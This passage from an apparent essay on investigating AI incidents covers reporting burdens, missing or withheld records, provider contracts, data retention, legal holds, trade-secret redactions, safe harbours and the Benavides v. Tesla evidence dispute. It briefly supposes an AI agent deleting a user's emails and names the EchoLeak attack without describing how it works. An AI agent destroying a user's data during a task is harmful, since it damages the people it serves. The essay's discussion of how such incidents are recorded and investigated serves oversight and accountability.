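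Over-reporting is a more serious problem. If the definition is vague and the fine for not reporting is large, a cautious lawyer will tell the company to report everything. If 10,000 deployers each reported one near miss a week, an agency would receive 520,000 reports a year. Fifty analysts who each read ten reports a day, 220 days a year, would read 110,000, or about a fifth.

The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year. It warns that the reports can be incomplete, inaccurate or biased, and that they can't show how often a device fails.

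The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can make reports less reliable. A reporting duty can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a duty that applies only to what a company finds in a risk assessment. Unless the law sets minimum standards for the assessment, the company can avoid reporting by assessing its risks carelessly or not at all.

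These are good arguments against asking every deployer for a detailed report on every error, but they are less persuasive against requiring logs, which an agency doesn't have to read until something goes wrong. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice during an emergency and a fuller report afterwards, with periodic reports for less urgent events. The FDA already lets manufacturers summarise many similar malfunctions in one quarterly report. Under a similar rule, the shop could report its 42 wrong promises and the number of conversations in a single line.

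## Why answers are missing or withheld

The shop must have kept the conversations to be able to report its 42 wrong promises, even in a single line. An outsider who asks for more may be told that nobody made the record, that the model's provider has it, that it contains personal data or trade secrets, or that the lawyers won't release it. Any of these reasons can be honest. It helps to ask for a separate reason for each missing record, because privacy might justify withholding a customer's messages but not the system prompt.

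### Nobody made the record

Recording everything costs money, and a small company may not know before its first incident which records it will need. AI Investigations, a website for people who investigate AI incidents, advises them to plan for evidence that nobody captured, that only one company holds, or that is limited to what the operator happened to keep. It also says there is no standard way to preserve the state of an agent's session.

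People can also destroy evidence while responding to an incident. An agent's current context may exist only in the computer's working memory, so killing the program can erase it. AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's passwords first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and killing it only as a last resort. This is sensible, but someone who sees an agent deleting their emails will probably kill it immediately, which is another reason for the software to save the context as it runs.

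What an investigator can infer from a gap depends on how reliably the software would have filled it. Take the firm that claims a person approves every external email, and suppose its log contains no approval for one of them. The investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that somebody approved the email and that nobody did. The chance that somebody approved it is then:

chance of no entry if somebody approved ÷ (chance of no entry if somebody approved + chance of no entry if nobody did)

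If an approval was as likely as not before anyone checked the records, and the software records 99% of approvals and never invents one, the chance that an approval happened despite a missing record is 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 1%. If the software records only 60% of approvals, the chance is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%, so the missing record is much weaker evidence that no approval was given.

A company that has a certain type of record for every day except the day of the incident should explain why that one is missing. If it never kept such records, their absence shows only that its record-keeping was poor.

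### The provider has the record

A provider can't open its systems to every customer. It may serve thousands of businesses, its logs may contain data from all of them, and it can't spare an engineer for a dispute over $14 in postage. But most of what a deployer needs is easy to supply if the two companies agree on it in advance.

| Contract term | What the shop should ask for |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Two weeks' warning before the provider changes or retires the model, and same-day notice of emergency fixes |
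| Version identifiers | The exact model snapshot, named in the data that comes back with every reply |
| Log access | The provider's copy of any request the shop identifies, and a way to stop the provider deleting it |
| Help with investigations | A named contact, a deadline for answers, and replays on the old snapshot after a serious incident |
| Permission to pass answers on | The right to show the provider's answers to a regulator, auditor or investigator in confidence |

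The last term is easy to forget. Without it, the shop might learn exactly what went wrong and be unable to tell anyone.

A small shop will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms. It can still log what its own software sends to the provider and what comes back, which would settle most of the boots case. Those logs wouldn't show what happens inside the provider's systems, such as the server fault that sent some of Anthropic's customers to the wrong machines in 2025. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues want developers to have secure access programmes ready so that investigators can work with the system on the premises or through a restricted connection.

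When a deployer says the provider won't answer, an investigator should ask to see the request and the reply, because the deployer may never have asked. A refusal isn't evidence that the model was at fault. But the investigator can fairly criticise a hospital that chose to use a tool without contract terms requiring the provider to answer.

### The record contains personal data

People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages. If a company keeps all these conversations, thieves, the police or a curious employee may later read them, and only deletion protects against all three.

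Major providers limit how long they keep data. Ezell and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they stored nothing by default. These terms can change and may differ between products, so an investigator should ask for the terms that applied on the day of the incident.

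Thirty days is a short time to keep records. The shop's assistant made its promise on 3 March, so under a 30-day rule the provider would have deleted its copy around 2 April. The shop told the provider about the problem on 15 March, which left 18 days to ask for the copy. When the shop read the first complaint on 12 March, the provider would already have deleted its copies of conversations from before about 10 February.

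With zero retention, the provider keeps no copy, so the deployer's log may be the only record. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. They suggest that strict eligibility rules for zero retention could at least reduce some kinds of incidents, such as misuse.

#### Keeping less for longer

A company doesn't have to choose between keeping everything and keeping nothing. Ezell and colleagues propose a default period for complete logs, with an extension if an investigation needs it. They would also allow longer periods where incidents are likelier or more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things from a user's account. The shop could use four tiers:

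| Record | Kept for |
|---|---|
| Times, version identifiers and codes for each conversation, without the text | Five years |
| Full text of ordinary conversations | 90 days |
| Full text of conversations with a refund promise, a failed lookup or a complaint | Two years |
| Anything relevant to a dispute | Until the dispute ends |

The periods are only examples, and a legal minimum may override them.

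Redaction can protect people in the records that remain. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping fuller ones for investigators. Each person's name should be replaced with its own label, such as "Customer 7", throughout the log so readers can still follow that person's actions. Careless redaction can remove evidence. In an attack like EchoLeak, the sender's email address is personal data, but it may also be the best clue to the attacker's identity.

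The last tier in the table is a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting records that a court may need. A hold can be very broad. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how the model had used their articles. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case.

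The duty to keep new chats ended that September, and the judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A random sample is enough to estimate how often a model reproduces articles, though it won't contain every instance. The original order didn't cover business customers with zero-retention agreements.

If a company deleted a record on a schedule set beforehand and applied to everyone, an investigator shouldn't infer anything about what the record contained. The important date is when the company learned of the problem. Routine deletion on 8 March, before the shop knew of any complaint, would be innocent. Letting the 3 March conversation disappear in April, three weeks after the shop learned of the complaint, would be careless at best.

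### The record contains trade secrets

A competitor can copy a published system prompt in minutes, and an attacker can use a published list of filter rules to get around them. But secrecy also keeps regulators ignorant. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, lists companies' use of trade secrecy and a shortage of in-house experts among the reasons regulators know less than developers. In one of its examples, Anthropic's chief executive warned publicly about AI and biosecurity while the internal studies behind the warning remained unpublished. This example also supports secrecy, since such studies could contain details that nobody should publish.

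#### Redacted crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields in their crash reports: the name of the automation version, whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Companies have to support each claim and give a reason for any item they can't answer.

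These three fields are among those outsiders need most. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* reports that Tesla redacts all three on virtually all of its driver-assistance reports, and has blacked out the narrative on 99.9% of them every year since 2019. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Tesla argues that publication would harm it financially, according to Electrek, which is very critical of Tesla on this subject. Because the version is hidden, the public can't tell whether one kind of crash stopped after an update.

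Electrek has worked around some of the redactions by matching the remaining fields, such as the city, month, car model, speed and time, to crashes in the local news. By mid-October 2026 it had matched nine fatal crashes. In Clute, Texas, police had suggested that a driver might have had a medical episode, but Tesla's report shows that driver assistance was engaged and that the car was travelling at 104 mph. This doesn't show that the system caused the crash, because NHTSA's 30-second window also covers systems that were already off by the time of the crash and failed attempts to switch one on.

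Tesla also used to redact the narratives for its automated-driving crashes, but in May 2026 it released all 17. Electrek concluded from them that most of the crashes were not the system's fault, though some were concerning. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two seem to have happened while a remote human operator was driving.

An investigator shouldn't assume that a redaction hides guilt, but also shouldn't give a company credit for evidence it keeps secret. While the crash narratives were redacted, Tesla couldn't fairly expect anyone to believe that most of the crashes were someone else's fault. A company's claim that information is confidential is also less convincing when its competitors routinely publish the same information.

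#### Showing secrets to a few people

Investigators can often see secret material without publishing it. In an on-site review, they read it on the company's premises and take away only notes, which the company may check first. This is the safest arrangement for system prompts, filter designs and weights, but it is slow, and the company can watch what investigators look at. With confidential access, the company sends copies under an agreement. Investigators can search these freely, but the risk of a leak is greater. The terms of either arrangement should let the company remove secrets but not conclusions, and should set a deadline for its review.

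Readers also need to know what is missing. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), placed in the public file of a defect investigation that August, explains that Tesla had requested confidentiality for its whole response, so no public version was available. A reader learns that Tesla replied and almost nothing else. A better statement would be, "The company removed two paragraphs on how its filter recognises card numbers. We have read them, and they don't affect our findings." Readers would still have to trust the writer, but they would know what they were trusting the writer about. METR partly did this in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

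### The record may be used in court

If a company writes a frank account of its mistake, people who sue it may use that account as evidence. If engineers expect a jury to read every incident review, they will write fewer and vaguer ones, and their colleagues will learn less from each failure.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) explain why one reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability. People report more if they don't fear fines, but fines are one of the main ways to hold a company responsible. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems.

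Aviation has had confidential safety reporting for decades. NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, collects the reports and removes the names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Wei and Heim add that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes itself, for groups such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians.

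By one estimate, 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. This shows that reporting can be nearly complete when many people have a way to report. It is weak evidence that people will report their own mistakes, since they rarely get into trouble for wildlife collisions.

#### What a safe harbour costs

Suppose the fine for a certain kind of AI incident is $2 million, and a regulator discovers one in five of the incidents that companies don't report. Staying silent then costs a company $400,000 on average, while reporting costs $2 million. Companies that care only about money will stay silent, and the regulator will learn of 20% of their incidents.

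A safe harbour could reduce the fine from $2 million to $300,000 for companies that report incidents promptly. Reporting would then cost companies less than staying silent, so the regulator could hear about nearly all incidents. The average penalty for an incident would fall from $400,000 to $300,000, which weakens deterrence, but by much less than the cut in the fine suggests. The regulator could make up for this by doubling the fine for concealment to $4 million and setting the reduced fine at $700,000.

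This calculation leaves out lawsuits and reputation, which may worry a company more than any fine. It also treats companies like pilots, who have a strong reason to be careful even if nobody punishes them, because they may die in a crash they cause. But when an AI company makes a mistake, its customers often bear most of the harm.

A safe harbour for AI companies should therefore be narrower than one for pilots. It could reduce fines without reducing compensation for victims, and exclude deliberate or repeated violations. It could also protect the company's written analysis but not the underlying logs, so that victims can still get the facts about a reported incident. GovAI recommends a trial, which seems wise because nobody knows how AI companies would respond. Gailmard and colleagues would require reports only for narrowly defined severe events and leave the rest voluntary.

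Companies sometimes disclose incidents despite the threat of fines. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* reports that most companies contact the agency directly as soon as they learn of a particularly noteworthy crash. NHTSA wrote this while asking to renew its reporting scheme, so it had a reason to describe the companies' cooperation favourably.

#### Benavides v. Tesla

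On 25 April 2019 a Tesla with the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had bent down to look for his phone. The two sides in the resulting lawsuit argued at length over a "snapshot", a package of data that a Tesla normally compiles and sends to the company after a crash.

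| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for crash data and for a video reconstructing what the car had detected. |
| May 2024 | Tesla told the court it had no car log data beyond what it had already produced. |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. |
| After October 2024 | Their experts recovered the snapshot from the car and found that Tesla had received it after the crash. |

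Tesla said it had searched its index for the car's two identifiers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. According to The Spokesman-Review, court documents showed that Tesla had sent the car an automated message confirming receipt. A search for that message in 2023 might have settled whether the car had sent the snapshot.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. They asked the judge to decide the case in their favour, or at least to treat the car as defective. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Such severe penalties require bad faith, harm to the other side's case, and a finding that a milder penalty would not be enough. She found that Tesla had been negligent but was not persuaded that it had withheld the data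 wilfully. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs its failure had caused.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, and the verdict against the company came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) then asked for a new trial, partly because the jury had heard so much about the data. Tesla said three witnesses had testified about nothing else. The judge had ruled the issue irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she was right, Tesla's poor search for the data cost it far more than the legal fees it had to repay.

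Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked for a reversal, and its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

Tesla's best argument is that nothing its staff did with the data after the crash could have made the car defective when it was sold. An investigator should likewise assess how evidence was handled separately from what the system did. Poor handling is itself a failure, but it is only indirect evidence about the system's behavior.

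In this case, a second copy of the record was in the car. When a company facing a lawsuit says it has no such record, the investigator should ask what records the system normally creates, where it sends copies, how the company searched, and who else might have a copy, without assuming that the company is either right or lying.

US federal courts let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. Investigators outside court don't have to follow that rule, but it is a good guide to how cautious they should be. They can draw a stronger inference if a company admits that it has a log but refuses to show it even to an independent reviewer in confidence, because confidential review removes most of the honest reasons for refusing.
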